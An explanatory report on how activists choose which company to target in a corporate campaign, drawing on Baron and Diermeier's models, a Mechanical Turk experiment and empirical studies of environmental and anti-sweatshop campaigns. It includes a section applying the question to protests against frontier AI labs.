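# Which Company to Target in a Corporate Campaign: The Most Responsive Firm, the Market Leader or the Worst Offender

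## How corporate campaigns work and who can be chosen as a target

A corporate campaign is an organised effort to make a named company meet a stated demand. Activists threaten the company with harm if it refuses, promise it a reward if it agrees, or do both. Environmental, labour and animal-welfare groups have run such campaigns for decades, over issues such as old-growth timber, sewing factories and hens' cages, and some people who fear the effects of artificial intelligence now run them against the companies that build it. Activists seldom have the means to press a whole industry at once, so they have to choose a target. At different times, campaigners have chosen the company most likely to give in, the biggest one and the one that behaves worst.

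Economists treat corporate campaigns as a form of private politics, a term that the Stanford economist David Baron introduced. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) applies it to conflicts in which each side tries to impose its will on the other without relying on the law or the government. Activists often take this route because they seem unlikely to get what they want from government. Michael Brune, who ran the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group, said that companies had proved more responsive to public opinion than some legislatures.

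### Demand, reward and harm

In the summer of 2000, Coca-Cola was sponsoring the Sydney Olympics, and its dispensing machines used hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. As Baron (2003) recounts in *Going Head to Head*, Greenpeace campaigned against the company rather than lobby the Australian government for a ban, and published a poster of Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap for people to paste on the machines. Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using the gases in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics.

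*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) models any such campaign as a take-it-or-leave-it offer with three terms: a demand, a reward for accepting it and a harm for rejecting it. The reward may be public praise, a seal of approval or a believable promise to leave the company alone afterwards. The harm may be a boycott, demonstrations, attacks on individual executives or trouble with recruiting on campuses. In practice, campaigns rely mainly on harm, because someone has to keep checking the holder of a seal and customers may not care about praise. The Rainforest Action Network avoided the word "boycott" because it thought sales lost to a campaign were too hard to prove to a company. It attacked companies' reputations instead, with days of action that each included up to 100 demonstrations.

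A company that weighs only its own profits will concede when the harm it avoids plus the reward it gains at least equals the cost of conceding, including any business lost to rivals that don't change. Conceding here means publicly agreeing to the demand, not necessarily carrying it out. Animal Charity Evaluators (2014), a group that assesses animal charities, warned that food companies often give themselves years to carry out a new welfare policy, and that outsiders may struggle to check whether they did.

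Campaigners apply much of their pressure out of public view. The Humane League, an animal charity, told the same evaluators that it began by writing to a company privately and offering to settle quietly. If that failed, it launched a petition and a website, then approached the press, the company's business partners and its investors, and sent people to hand out leaflets at the door. The Humane Society of the United States was in talks with about 100 food companies at a time and counted only four larger campaigns in ten years. These are the campaigners' own accounts from 2014, so they may be flattering, but they suggest that public campaigns, the ones outsiders can study, are a small and unrepresentative share of all corporate campaigning.

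### Why press one company

The simplest reason to target a single company is that consumers can avoid it more easily than a whole industry. Baron and Diermeier give the example of petrol, where a motorist can easily drive past one brand's stations but would find it much harder to stop buying petrol altogether. Greenpeace took advantage of this in 1995, when Shell's British company planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil storage buoy. Activists occupied it on 30 April, accompanied by journalists. By June, German motorists were boycotting Shell stations and sales there had fallen by 20 to 30 per cent. Shell UK dropped the plan that month.

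Soon after Shell gave up its plan to sink the Brent Spar buoy, an article in *Nature* concluded that sinking it would probably have done little damage, and Greenpeace apologised for greatly overestimating the oil left inside. Shell gave way because it was easy to hurt, but how easily a company can be hurt has no bearing on whether the demand is a good one. The case was not typical either. Baron thinks it likely that most boycotts fail and that people remember the ones that worked.

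A second consideration is money. RAN, which had an annual budget of $2 million to $2.5 million, expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year. It planned to run no more than three at once.

Activists also hope that the target's rivals will change. A company that sees a competitor give way under pressure may change its own practices to avoid being targeted next. This report uses "spread" to mean the adoption of the demanded change by firms the activists did not target. Spread makes it rational to target one company when the grievance is with forty. The prospect of rivals changing also affects the target's own decision. A company that concedes alone bears a cost its competitors avoid, which is a good reason to refuse, but it can expect that disadvantage to be brief if it thinks activists will soon target those competitors too.

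### Direct and market campaigns

In a direct campaign, activists press the company whose conduct they want to change. In a market campaign, they press its customers, suppliers or financiers. (Baron and Diermeier use "corporate campaign" only for the direct kind; here it covers both.) Market campaigns suit companies that the public doesn't deal with directly. Few people could boycott Boise Cascade, a timber company that logged old-growth forests, because few knowingly bought anything from it. RAN therefore went to businesses that sold or used its kind of product and dealt with the public, among them the copy-shop chain Kinko's, which quickly agreed to stop buying. Boise Cascade, facing the loss of part of its market, agreed to stop logging old growth.

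Activists can also put pressure on a company through the firms that supply it with services. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a radical animal-rights group, wanted to hurt the testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences, so it targeted Huntingdon's bank, insurance broker, auditor and local taxi firms. Activists therefore have more possible targets than the companies in an industry, and they may target a firm only because it does business with a company they oppose.

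### Four kinds of target

People who argue about target choice tend to run together four descriptions of a company that are logically separate.

A responsive firm is one that is likely to concede when pressed. Baron and Diermeier cite McDonald's, which had responded to demands for humane treatment of farm animals. They contrast responsive firms with recalcitrant ones, which will not concede however much a campaign harms them, perhaps because their managers refuse on principle to yield to coercion. Activists cannot observe responsiveness directly, so they infer it from signs such as a sympathetic chief executive or a recent scandal that has left the company without the credibility to fight.

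The market leader is the firm with the largest market share or the strongest brand in its industry. It is an attractive target because it is visible and its decisions often influence competitors.

The laggard is the company with the worst practices on the issue. When British campaigners launched a boycott of Esso, ExxonMobil's European petrol brand, in 2001, they conceded that all oil companies shared the blame for global warming but said Esso stood out because it refused to accept that burning oil caused the warming. Most people's moral intuition is to punish the laggard.

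A firm counts as careful if it either has better practices than its rivals or makes stronger public claims to have them. BP was the careful firm of the oil industry at the time of the Esso boycott. It had accepted the case for acting on climate change in 1997 and set itself emissions targets. It was also the largest oil producer on Alaska's North Slope, and when it sought to drill in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, activists used its reputation to put pressure on it. A Greenpeace campaigner said in 2001 that BP had built its brand on being environmentally friendly, and that this motivated Greenpeace to hold it to its implicit promises. In November 2002 BP left the lobbying group that was trying to open the refuge to drilling, though the campaign may not have been the cause.

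Careful companies are not always responsive, though BP seems to have been both. A good record can make a company ashamed to refuse a campaign's demands, but it can also give the company the confidence and evidence to refuse them. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson demanded that the brewer Anheuser-Busch place 15 per cent of its bank deposits and purchases with black-owned firms and make 15 per cent of its wholesalers black. The company already kept $10 million in minority-owned banks, and minorities made up 18 per cent of its staff. It fought the demands because it believed its programmes were among the best in the country. One of its black directors followed Jackson from city to city, holding press conferences of his own, and in 1983 Jackson backed down without the agreement he had sought.

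A company can fit several descriptions at once. RAN chose to press Ford over climate change rather than General Motors, which had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had one prominent brand, while General Motors had nine. Ford's chairman, Bill Ford, had a reputation as an environmentalist, and RAN thought the company's leadership would be responsive. Ford had also pledged to raise the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25 per cent and then abandoned the pledge, and it had the lowest average fuel economy of the American carmakers. Nike was the industry leader when labour activists began targeting it in 1988, and researchers found its suppliers among the worst offenders, according to den Hond, de Bakker and de Haan (2010), in *The sequential patterning of tactics*.

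A company's label can also change over time. Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, describes how Nike denied responsibility for its factories for years and later became, in the view of the researchers it interviewed, arguably one of the companies most receptive to activists. Because labels overlap and change, it is hard to learn from individual cases. If a company that is at once the market leader, the worst offender and the most responsive firm gives in, observers cannot tell which of the three mattered.

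### Four aims

Which company makes the best target depends on what the activists want from the campaign, and they may want quite different things.

If the aim is a concession from the target, the responsive firm is the natural choice, ideally one that can meet the demand cheaply. But such a firm may have been about to change anyway, so the campaign may have added little to an easy win. Animal Charity Evaluators guessed that advocates generally brought food companies' welfare policies forward by one to ten years, but admitted that it had no direct evidence for the figure.

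Den Hond and colleagues point out, though, that activists often care more about an industry than about any one firm in it. In that case, they aim to set a norm. Josh Balk of the Humane Society said that the first victory in a sector is the hardest and that competitors find it difficult to hold out once a line of companies has adopted a policy. In the campaign against gestation crates, the narrow stalls that confine breeding sows, he said the leaders that went first included McDonald's among restaurants and Safeway among grocers. The evaluators add that a policy impresses legislators and other companies more when it comes from large firms with no reputation for kindness to animals. If that is right, a concession from a careful firm sets a weaker precedent, since rivals can dismiss it as peculiar to that firm. Setting a norm can also mean attacking conduct that existing rules allow. *NGO campaign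 types and company responses* (Yaziji and Doh, 2010) distinguishes "watchdog" campaigns, which hold a firm to standards already in force, from "proxy war" campaigns, which use a firm to contest the standards themselves.

Activists may also choose a target to attract public attention. Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox (2016), in *Through the mud or in the boardroom*, summarise earlier research as finding that activists tend to target larger, more visible, consumer-facing firms in order to draw the media to their cause. A firm that resists can serve this purpose, perhaps better than a responsive one, because a quick concession ends the story. But a campaign can attract a lot of attention and change very little. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2026), in *NGO Activism*, studied about 2,500 campaigns against American firms and compared those timed for the annual general meeting with those that came before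 it. Campaigns timed for the meeting brought news coverage, online searches and donations, but barely affected that year's shareholder proposals, because most shareholders had already voted. Earlier campaigns won more votes for social and environmental proposals, and the firms' ratings on those issues improved afterwards. The study compared the timing of campaigns rather than the choice of target, so it cannot rank targets.

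Finally, activists may want to shrink the industry. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a threatened company ends up with lower profits whether it concedes or refuses, and lower profits discourage investment. Some campaigners disclaim this aim; a RAN board member said that the group was not out to hurt corporations and that they could thrive if the same rules applied to all. For campaigners who do want a smaller industry, boycotting one brand is a poor tool, because a boycott works by sending customers to competitors. They would do better to target a company whose concession raises costs across the industry, or a bank or supplier that many of the companies share.

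### The choice among AI companies

Activists who want to slow or stop the development of the most capable general-purpose AI models now face the same choice among the frontier AI labs, the handful of companies that produce them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic makes Claude and has a reputation for putting safety first. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, builds models of its own, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. If activists should punish the worst offender, Anthropic should come last on the list, yet in September 2025 a protester named Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside its offices, as The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported, and others have protested there since. One sympathiser argued at the time that many of Anthropic's employees care about safety and would argue about the protest among themselves,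 that its chief executive had warned of the dangers in public and would look inconsistent if he were responsible for any action against the strike, and that its managers were more likely than OpenAI's to agree to a meeting. This is an argument for targeting a responsive firm, and it assumes that Anthropic is responsive as well as careful. Some people doubt that it is even careful. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that Anthropic has always fallen short in preventing harm to people. A firm that concedes may also fall behind its rivals. In November 2026 about 150 people rallied outside OpenAI to ask for a treaty between the United States and China, and one of them, whom Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* quotes from the AFP news agency, said he wanted a treaty because OpenAI will take the lead if only Anthropic slows down.

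## Economic models of target choice

A firm inclined to agree to a campaign's demands may still be a poor target, because it is hard to embarrass or because the change would cost it so much that it can offer only a little. Campaigners who press the firm most likely to concede are therefore assuming that this likelihood matters more than anything else about the firm. Baron and Diermeier's take-it-or-leave-it model weighs these factors on a single scale. They circulated it as a working paper in August 2005. The version published in 2007 keeps the same framework, but its abstract no longer mentions the supply of activism (how groups find money and staff) and adds credible commitment (whether a target has reason to believe what activists promise and threaten).

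### The offer and the gain

The model has one activist group and one firm. A number, x, measures the firm's practices. A higher x pleases the activists and lowers the firm's profit, π(x). The firm starts at x₀. The activists move first by announcing a demand x₁, a reward r if the firm complies and a harm h if it refuses. Baron and Diermeier assume that the activists deliver the reward or harm as announced, since a group that runs many campaigns needs its later targets to believe it.

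In symbols, a firm that cares only about profit concedes if

π(x₁) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

The left side is what the firm gets by agreeing, and the right side is what it gets by refusing. Activists have no reason to leave the firm better off than they must, so they raise the demand until the two sides are equal. The firm therefore ends up worse off by h whether it agrees or refuses, and Baron and Diermeier remark that this makes a campaign similar to extortion.

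Activists can't tell responsive firms from recalcitrant ones, but they have an estimate, p, of the probability that the one they face is responsive. If v(x) is the value they place on the firm's practices, c(r) the cost to them of providing the reward and g(h) the cost of inflicting the harm, their expected gain from the campaign is

G = p[v(x₁) − v(x₀) − c(r)] − (1 − p)g(h)

Activists have to deliver the promised reward only if the firm agrees, and carry out the threatened harm only if it refuses. If they are fairly sure the firm will agree, they can threaten severe harm with little risk of having to carry it out, and a bigger threat lets them demand more. So the model predicts that activists will make the harshest threats against the companies most likely to agree. Against a firm that will probably refuse, they expect to have to carry out the threat, so they keep it small and rely more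 on the reward.

### A worked example

Baron and Diermeier then choose simple functions. Each unit of improvement is worth γ to the activists and costs the firm η in profit. A reward costs the activists αr² and harm costs them βh², so that doubling the harm quadruples the bill. The best campaign then has these terms:

Reward: r = γ / (2ηα)

Harm: h = pγ / (2ηβ(1 − p))

Improvement demanded: x₁ − x₀ = γ[pα + (1 − p)β] / (2η²αβ(1 − p))

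Gain: G = pγ²[pα + (1 − p)β] / (4η²αβ(1 − p))

When γ and all the cost parameters equal 1, the gain simplifies to p / (4(1 − p)). The top two rows of the table below use that case, and the later rows raise one cost at a time.

| Firm | p | Reward | Harm | Improvement demanded | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to concede | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Unlikely to concede | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
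| Likely to concede, but change costs it four times as much (η = 4) | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.0625 |
| Likely to concede, but four times as costly to harm (β = 4) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

A firm that is four times as likely to concede is worth sixteen times as much to the activists, because they win four times as often and ask for four times as much.

That advantage disappears if the responsive firm's marginal cost of conceding is four times higher. Because η is squared in the formula, its gain falls to 0.0625, the same as that of the firm that will probably refuse. Since η includes business lost to rivals, a responsive firm in a highly competitive industry may be no better a target than one that will probably refuse but could change cheaply. The cost of doing harm has a smaller but still substantial effect, which explains the appeal of companies with one famous brand. Baron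 and Diermeier interpret the Rainforest Action Network's choice of Ford over General Motors as a case of higher p and lower β.

The 1.0 in the top row probably overstates the gain from targeting the responsive firm. If that firm refuses, inflicting the harm of 2.0 costs the activists 4.0, four times what they expected to gain from the whole campaign, so they would be tempted to walk away. Baron and Diermeier addressed this problem in a 2006 draft. A group that runs repeated campaigns has reason to carry out its threats if its horizon is long enough. But for any given degree of patience, the temptation to shirk becomes too strong once p is high enough, so the firms most likely to concede will not face the full campaign given by the formula. The demand and threat in the formula also grow without limit as p approaches 1, and no group could pay for an unlimited threat.

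The same draft considers activists who can only reward firms or only harm them. With all parameters at 1, an activist who can only harm gains 0.8 from the firm with p = 0.8 and 0.0125 from the firm with p = 0.2, a ratio of 64 to 1. An activist who can only reward gains 0.2 and 0.05, a ratio of 4 to 1. By this reasoning, the most confrontational groups should care most about picking a responsive firm.

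### Where current practices come in

The firm's starting point, x₀, affects the demand but does not appear in the formula for the gain. The demand on the firm in the top row is 2.5 above x₀, so a better firm faces a more ambitious demand. But the activists gain as much from moving a good firm 2.5 units as from moving a bad one. If two firms are equally responsive and equally costly to press, the example gives no reason to prefer the worse offender.

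This follows from assuming that v and π are both linear, so that each unit of improvement is worth the same to activists and costs the firm the same, however much the firm has already improved. That is implausible for many issues. Removing a cage from a nearly cage-free supply chain presumably matters less than removing one of the first million, and a factory that has already fixed the cheap problems has only expensive ones left. Suppose each further improvement costs a careful firm twice as much as it would cost a laggard. With p = 0.8 for both, the activists' gain is 0.25 from the careful firm and 1.0 from the laggard.

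Baron and Diermeier's assumptions imply that, other things equal, a laggard is at least as good a target as a firm with better practices, although they call the general effect of current practices on the gain ambiguous. Under their assumptions about v and π, each successive improvement is worth the same or less to the activists and costs the firm the same or more. A given amount of pressure therefore produces no more improvement from a better firm than from a worse one, and the activists value that improvement no more highly. The laggard is the better target if successive improvements become less valuable to the activists or more costly to the firm.

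Other things may not be equal. Baron and Diermeier suggest that timber companies in the north-western United States, where state rules were already strict, might find further change cheaper than companies in the less regulated south. In that case, the better-behaved firms would have the lower η.

Bad practices can also help activists by winning them public sympathy. In an extension of the model, a target can fight the campaign, for instance by giving the public its side of the story. The chance that the campaign survives the fight is

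q = θh / (θh + f)

where f is how hard the firm fights and θ is how much the public supports the campaign. If each extra unit of fighting costs the firm the same, and the fight is over quickly, the earlier formulas still hold with p multiplied by q. Responsive firms are still the best targets, all else equal, but the public's view of the company now counts too. Suppose a well-regarded firm with p = 0.8 has an even chance of defeating a campaign that strikes the public as unfair. The effective probability is 0.4 and the gain is 0.17. A laggard with p = 0.5 that nobody will defend yields 0.25. Baron and Diermeier don't work through this comparison, though they do say that a company's current practices may influence sympathy for a campaign against it.

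### Improving early

A firm that expects a campaign might try to prevent it by changing first. In the example, the activists expect to gain 1.0 from pressing the firm with p = 0.8, so they would be willing to leave it alone if it voluntarily improved by 1.0. The firm expects to lose 2.0 from a campaign, so it would be willing to improve by up to 2.0 to avoid one. Any improvement between 1.0 and 2.0 leaves both sides at least as well off as a campaign would, and is smaller than the 2.5 that activists would otherwise demand.

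Once the firm has improved by 1.0, however, it is as attractive a target as before, because the activists' gain from a campaign does not depend on where the firm starts. The activists can still launch the campaign and demand a further 2.5. The firm then loses 3.0 in total, compared with 2.0 if it had waited. A firm that foresees this does nothing. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side makes an investment it can't take back and the other then exploits it.

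Activists could solve the problem by building a reputation for sparing firms that improve early. This would be in their interest, since they would get improvements without paying for campaigns. But no group can commit the others to do the same. Baron and Diermeier give the example of Starbucks, which more radical groups targeted because it had accommodated moderate ones. They also quote Paul Argenti, who interviewed the activist group Global Exchange and concluded that Starbucks had made a better target for the group's fair-trade coffee campaign than a larger company without the same emphasis on social responsibility would have. In his view, truly socially responsible companies are more likely to be attacked.

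If activists target a company because it has already changed its practices, other companies may learn not to change theirs. The gain from a single campaign does not include that loss. The loss should be smaller if activists can show that they chose the company for another reason, such as its market share.

### Acting tough

In the table, the firm with p = 0.8 loses 2.0 when activists target it, while the firm with p = 0.2 loses only 0.125. Being thought responsive increases a firm's loss, so a responsive firm has good reason to hide its responsiveness.

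Baron and Diermeier assume that firms are either hard or soft and that activists watch their public behavior. A firm can look hard by fighting shareholder resolutions, suing regulators or backing industry lobbies. Oil companies did this by supporting the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed strong action on global warming, or Arctic Power, the drilling lobby that BP left in 2002. Hard firms do such things anyway, while soft firms find them costly but may do them as a bluff.

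Suppose that half of all firms are hard, with p = 0.2, and half are soft, with p = 0.8. If no soft firm bluffs, activists who see tough behaviour know that they face a hard firm and threaten harm of only 0.125. If half the soft firms bluff, a third of the tough-looking firms are soft, so the activists' estimate of p for such a firm rises to 0.4 and the harm they threaten to 0.33. A soft firm faces 0.33 if it bluffs and 2.0 if it reveals itself, so it gains from bluffing as long as the bluff costs it less than the difference. Hard firms are slightly worse off because they face the higher threat too.

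Activism can therefore make matters worse. Firms that would have given way quietly may lobby against regulation, or fight lawsuits they would rather settle, to avoid looking like easy targets. Corporate responsibility policies, by contrast, make a firm look like an easier target. This effect, like the hold-up problem, arises because activists tend to choose responsive firms, and it harms future campaigns.

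### Competing to avoid selection

When activists can press only one of two firms, each may try to improve a little more than the other in the hope of diverting the campaign. Baron and Diermeier compare this to an auction in which firms bid to be left alone. The bidding stops when improving costs a firm as much as the harm it hopes to avoid. In the example, with p = 0.8 for both firms, each improves by 2.0, for a total of 4.0, compared with the 2.5 that activists would have demanded from a single target.

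The 2005 paper makes the stronger claim that each firm ends up above the level activists would have demanded from it in a campaign. The paper's own limit on bidding rules this out. A firm would improve by 2.0 to avoid harm alone, but a campaign also offers a reward, for which it would improve by another 0.5. In the 2006 draft, Baron and Diermeier claim only that the total change is greater than from targeting one firm, and say this holds if the threatened harm exceeds the reward. That condition can easily fail. If both firms have p = 0.2, the harm is 0.125 and the reward 0.5, so the two firms together improve by only 0.25, far less than the 0.625 that a campaign would have demanded from one of them. The race therefore works best in industries where activists already believe the firms are responsive.

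The result is also hard to reconcile with the finding that current practices do not affect the gain. A firm can divert a campaign by improving only if improvement makes it a less rewarding target. In the straight-line example, improvement has this effect only if the activists commit to a fixed final demand and credit the firm for what it has already done. If improvements become less valuable or more costly as practices get better, improving diverts the campaign without that commitment.

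Firms dislike the race because both pay for improvements and activists may still pressure one of them. They can escape it by acting together. Over 90 per cent of the members of the American forest products industry joined the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which sets a common standard for forest management. Activists who hope to set competitors against each other may instead prompt them to agree on their own standard.

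### When the two firms are rivals

In Baron and Diermeier's contest, the two firms do not compete for customers. Another group of models adds that competition and builds on Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*. In that model, firms face no activist demand that they must accept or refuse. A firm spends money on better conduct because this tends to improve its reputation, which a campaign tends to damage. Each gain in reputation is worth less to the firm than the last.

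If each gain in reputation is worth less than the last, a firm with a bad reputation has more to gain from good works than a firm with a good one. A campaign that damages a company's reputation therefore leads it to do more good works later, even if the company never concedes anything. The risk of such damage also leads the firm to do more now, as a kind of insurance. If each gain in reputation were worth more than the last, Abito and colleagues note, activists would do better to help the firm build its reputation.

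*Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* (Abito, Diermeier and Besanko, 2019) extends the analysis to two possible targets. If the firms are in different industries, activists tend to focus on the one with the weaker reputation or the one whose profits are more sensitive to reputation. That sensitivity helps explain why market campaigns pressure well-known retailers rather than the obscure suppliers that do the harm.

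When activists choose between two firms in the same industry, their choice depends on how closely the firms compete. If the firms sell differentiated products and customers don't readily switch between them, activists tend to target the firm inclined to do more voluntarily. That might be the market leader or a firm that cares more about its future profits. When competition is strong, as in commodities, activists target the firm inclined to do less.

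A plausible reason for the reversal is that in a commodity market, the business a careful firm loses goes to a rival that behaves worse, which undoes some of the good a campaign against the careful firm might do. Whatever the reason, the finding implies that activists with the same goal should target the careful firm in one industry and the laggard in another. Applying the result to AI labs requires first deciding how closely they compete.

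### Confrontational and cooperative activists

The models so far give all activists the same style, but many groups specialise in either running hostile campaigns or offering companies advice and an endorsement. Baron (2012), in *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics*, models a market with one confrontational activist, one cooperative activist and two firms, one that only maximises profit and one that is socially responsible. Baron finds that the stronger the threat from the confrontational activist, the harder both firms compete to work with the cooperative one. When campaigns occur, the confrontational activist faces the profit-maximising firm and the cooperative activist works with the responsible one.

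*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) turned a version of this model into an online experiment with two fictional firms, Adcom and Tracker, which identify internet users for advertisers. Adcom already had a basic privacy policy, while Tracker had none and cared only about profit. A cooperative group called PrivacyPlus could work with one firm and give it a privacy seal worth $20. A confrontational group called Stryker would then campaign against the other firm, which would have to give up revenue equal to the loss the campaign threatened.

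The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each of them one role. After dropping people who had misunderstood the game, they had 837 usable responses. Players acting as PrivacyPlus chose between randomly generated offers from the two firms. The offers were equal on average, but 69 per cent of these players chose Adcom. In one version, players acting as Stryker could spend a different amount against each firm, and they spent an average of about $12 to $13 against Adcom and $20 to $21 against Tracker.

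So the confrontational players went easy on the careful firm and the cooperative players preferred to work with it. The payoffs gave them no reason to do either, because both activists were paid only for new improvements, not for Adcom's existing policy. PrivacyPlus players were more likely to choose Adcom if they expected to get a strong policy from the firm they picked, which suggests that some saw it as more willing to concede. Giving Adcom credit for the $10 it already sacrificed through its privacy policy would not explain why 53 per cent chose it even when its offer was worse than Tracker's by more than that amount.

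The players acting as the firms seem to have expected this treatment. Those playing Adcom offered a little less privacy protection than those playing Tracker when facing the same threat. Baron and colleagues then combined the players' choices in 120,000 simulated games for each version. When Stryker could vary its spending but had to spend at least $10 on a campaign, Adcom, the careful firm, offered about $45 of protection and Tracker about $53. PrivacyPlus, the friendly partner, chose Adcom more than 60 per cent of the time despite the lower offer.

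This looks like the reverse of the advice from the 2005 model, in which confrontational activists have the most to gain from targeting a responsive firm, but the two models address different questions. In the 2016 game every firm that Stryker targets concedes, so p is effectively 1 for both firms and responsiveness can't guide the choice. Stryker doesn't pick its target either, since it gets whichever firm PrivacyPlus rejects. The experiment measures favouritism among people earning between $1.00 and $1.50 for about ten minutes' work. Baron and colleagues say they meant it to show the direction and size of such effects, not to test the theory. Professional campaigners may be less sentimental, or may have seen enough broken promises to be harder on firms that advertise their good conduct.

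The more useful result for campaigners may be that a stronger threat from Stryker, the radical activist, raises what both firms offer PrivacyPlus, the moderate one. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. It gives moderates, or the donors who fund them, a reason to pay for radicals' campaigns. PrivacyPlus players could give Stryker $0, $10 or $20. They gave $8.60 on average, although 32 per cent gave nothing. Some real donors fund both kinds of group. In 2013 the Tides Foundation, an American grant-maker, gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network and over $100,000 to the Environmental Defense Fund, which works with companies such as Walmart.

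A movement with both confrontational and cooperative groups can press the laggard while bargaining with the careful firm, which has more to offer because it wants to stay out of trouble. The arrangement can break down. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, then ended the truce in 2009 over how the company's chickens were slaughtered. It thought McDonald's had fallen behind Burger King and Wendy's, and launched a campaign called "McCruelty".

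### What the models leave out

The biggest omission is the spread of concessions within an industry. In the basic model, activists care only about the practices of the firm they press, so they gain no more from a concession that many competitors copy than from one that none copy. Rivals matter only because they affect the cost of conceding and because firms compete to avoid being targeted by changing their practices before a campaign. Baron and Diermeier acknowledge that the model does not determine whether activists should press an industry's firms one after another or all at once. Their comparison of two potential targets assumes that the firms do not affect each other's business.

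Extending the worked example shows how much spread could matter. Suppose that three rivals would copy any concession by a reluctant market leader (p = 0.2), while none would copy the careful firm (p = 0.8). Each unit of improvement by the leader is then worth four times as much to the activists. Because the gain rises with the square of γ, the leader's gain increases sixteenfold, from 0.0625 to 1.0, making the two firms equally good targets. If more than three rivals would follow the leader, activists should prefer it, even though it will probably refuse.

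A costly concession by a careful firm can also send customers to a worse competitor, in which case the industry as a whole may end up no better. The firm's cost of conceding includes this loss of customers, which makes the firm less likely to agree to much. But the activists' gain does not include the damage done by the competitor's extra sales.

The models also assume that a company will carry out the changes it concedes. Baron and Diermeier observe that courts can seldom enforce the agreements that end campaigns, and that no target had accepted an enforceable one from the Rainforest Action Network. A company that agrees readily may be just as quick to break its promise. Activists should value a concession less if they doubt the firm will keep its word, and this could make a responsive firm a less attractive target.

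Finally, activists in the model start with an estimate of p, the probability that each firm will concede, and most of the results depend on that estimate being roughly right. The evidence available to activists may be a poor guide, and firms have an incentive to mislead them. Baron and Diermeier wrote in 2005 that no rigorous study had explained why activists choose the targets they do.

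## Statistical studies of which firms activists choose

*Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) was one of the first attempts to test a theory of target choice against data. It used a simple model of a campaign to predict which kinds of firm activists would press, then compared the predictions with environmental campaigns against American companies. *Private Politics Daily* (Breitinger and Bonardi, 2016) puts the sample at 552 campaigns against 273 firms between 1988 and 2003. Activists were less likely to target smaller and less visible firms.

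Reporters notice large firms more readily, which would make them attractive targets for a group that wants publicity. But large firms also tend to do more damage, so a group that cared only about pollution would end up targeting them too. The finding that activists target large firms is therefore weak evidence of their motives.

Lenox and Eesley also argued that activists need more resources to do a given amount of harm to a company with plenty of cash, because it can pay for lawyers and public relations staff. This is a form of Baron and Diermeier's cost-of-harm parameter, and it suggests that activists should prefer firms that are short of cash. Other researchers expect activists to prefer rich and successful companies, because they attract the press.

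### Does bad conduct attract activists?

Some evidence supports the view that activists go after the worst offenders. Breitinger and Bonardi describe a 2004 study by Rehbein, Waddock and Graves of 1,944 shareholder resolutions on labour and environmental issues at 600 American firms in the 1990s. Companies with poorer social performance received significantly more of them. A shareholder resolution is a proposal that investors put to a vote at the annual meeting, and people who file one need a well-known target less than people who organise a boycott.

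Breitinger and Bonardi studied the everyday criticism of companies online and in the media, which is more routine than a campaign. Their data cover criticism of 451 multinational companies from 2006 to 2009. The companies were based in 26 countries and criticised over their operations in 114. They reasoned that if critics were simply monitoring companies, they would criticise harm where it occurred, often in places where governments are too weak to prevent abuses. Strategic critics would instead concentrate on firms that an audience already knew and cared about.

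The results favoured the second account. Critics concentrated on large, visible companies in industries close to consumers, such as food and clothing, or in controversial ones, such as tobacco and mining. The companies also tended to come from countries with well-educated populations, high living standards and low unemployment. Breitinger and Bonardi conclude that activists are an imperfect substitute for weak governments, because they leave many firms with little scrutiny. Such countries may also have more journalists and campaigners to record what their companies do, so some of the pattern may come from where the observers live rather than whom they choose to criticise.

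### Which clothing companies activists shamed

In the 1990s, anti-sweatshop activists accused American clothing and shoe companies of selling goods made by underpaid or abused workers. The sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child, in *Shaming the Corporation* (2014), followed 151 large companies in the industry from 1993 to 2000. They read 1,467 articles from two trade journals, *Bobbin* and *Women's Wear Daily*, and recorded every protest, leafleting campaign, solidarity picket and human rights lawsuit aimed at a company in the sample. Activists targeted 26.5 per cent of the companies, about 40, at least once, and targeted 60 per cent of those in more than one year.

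Bartley and Child's sample includes companies that nobody targeted, so they could estimate how much each characteristic changed a company's odds of being a target in a given year. Larger companies were more likely to be targets. With size held constant, a company that advertised heavily or had a celebrated brand had more than twice the odds of one that did not. A good reputation in the business world multiplied the odds by nearly 2.5, which would raise a 10 per cent chance to a little over 20 per cent.

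The type of company mattered even more. Before Bartley and Child controlled for brand and reputation, firms that design and market branded goods but own no factories had nearly 20 times the odds of being targeted that general retailers had. Controlling for these factors narrowed the gap but did not close it. Bartley suspected that conduct explained some of the rest. He told the magazine Stanford Social Innovation Review that these firms spent so heavily on marketing that they were probably more ruthless than others in squeezing their suppliers. If he is right, activists were to some extent choosing worse offenders, but the study had no direct measure of working conditions, so it can't show whether he is.

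Two neighbouring factories in Mexico show how little a firm's conduct could matter to whether activists target it. One was dark and cramped and sewed shirts for the sportswear maker Tultex. The other made jeans for Liz Claiborne and had much the same wages, hours and recruitment of young women. Activists scrutinised Liz Claiborne over its Central American suppliers but left Tultex alone. Tultex invested little in its brands and was not highly regarded in the business world.

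Bartley and Child also found that companies that had a unionised American workforce and shifted production overseas were no more likely than others to be targets. This contradicts the argument, made by economists hostile to the movement, that unions used it to punish companies for moving jobs abroad. Companies that made clothing with university logos were no more likely to be targets either, although student protests had drawn attention to several of them.

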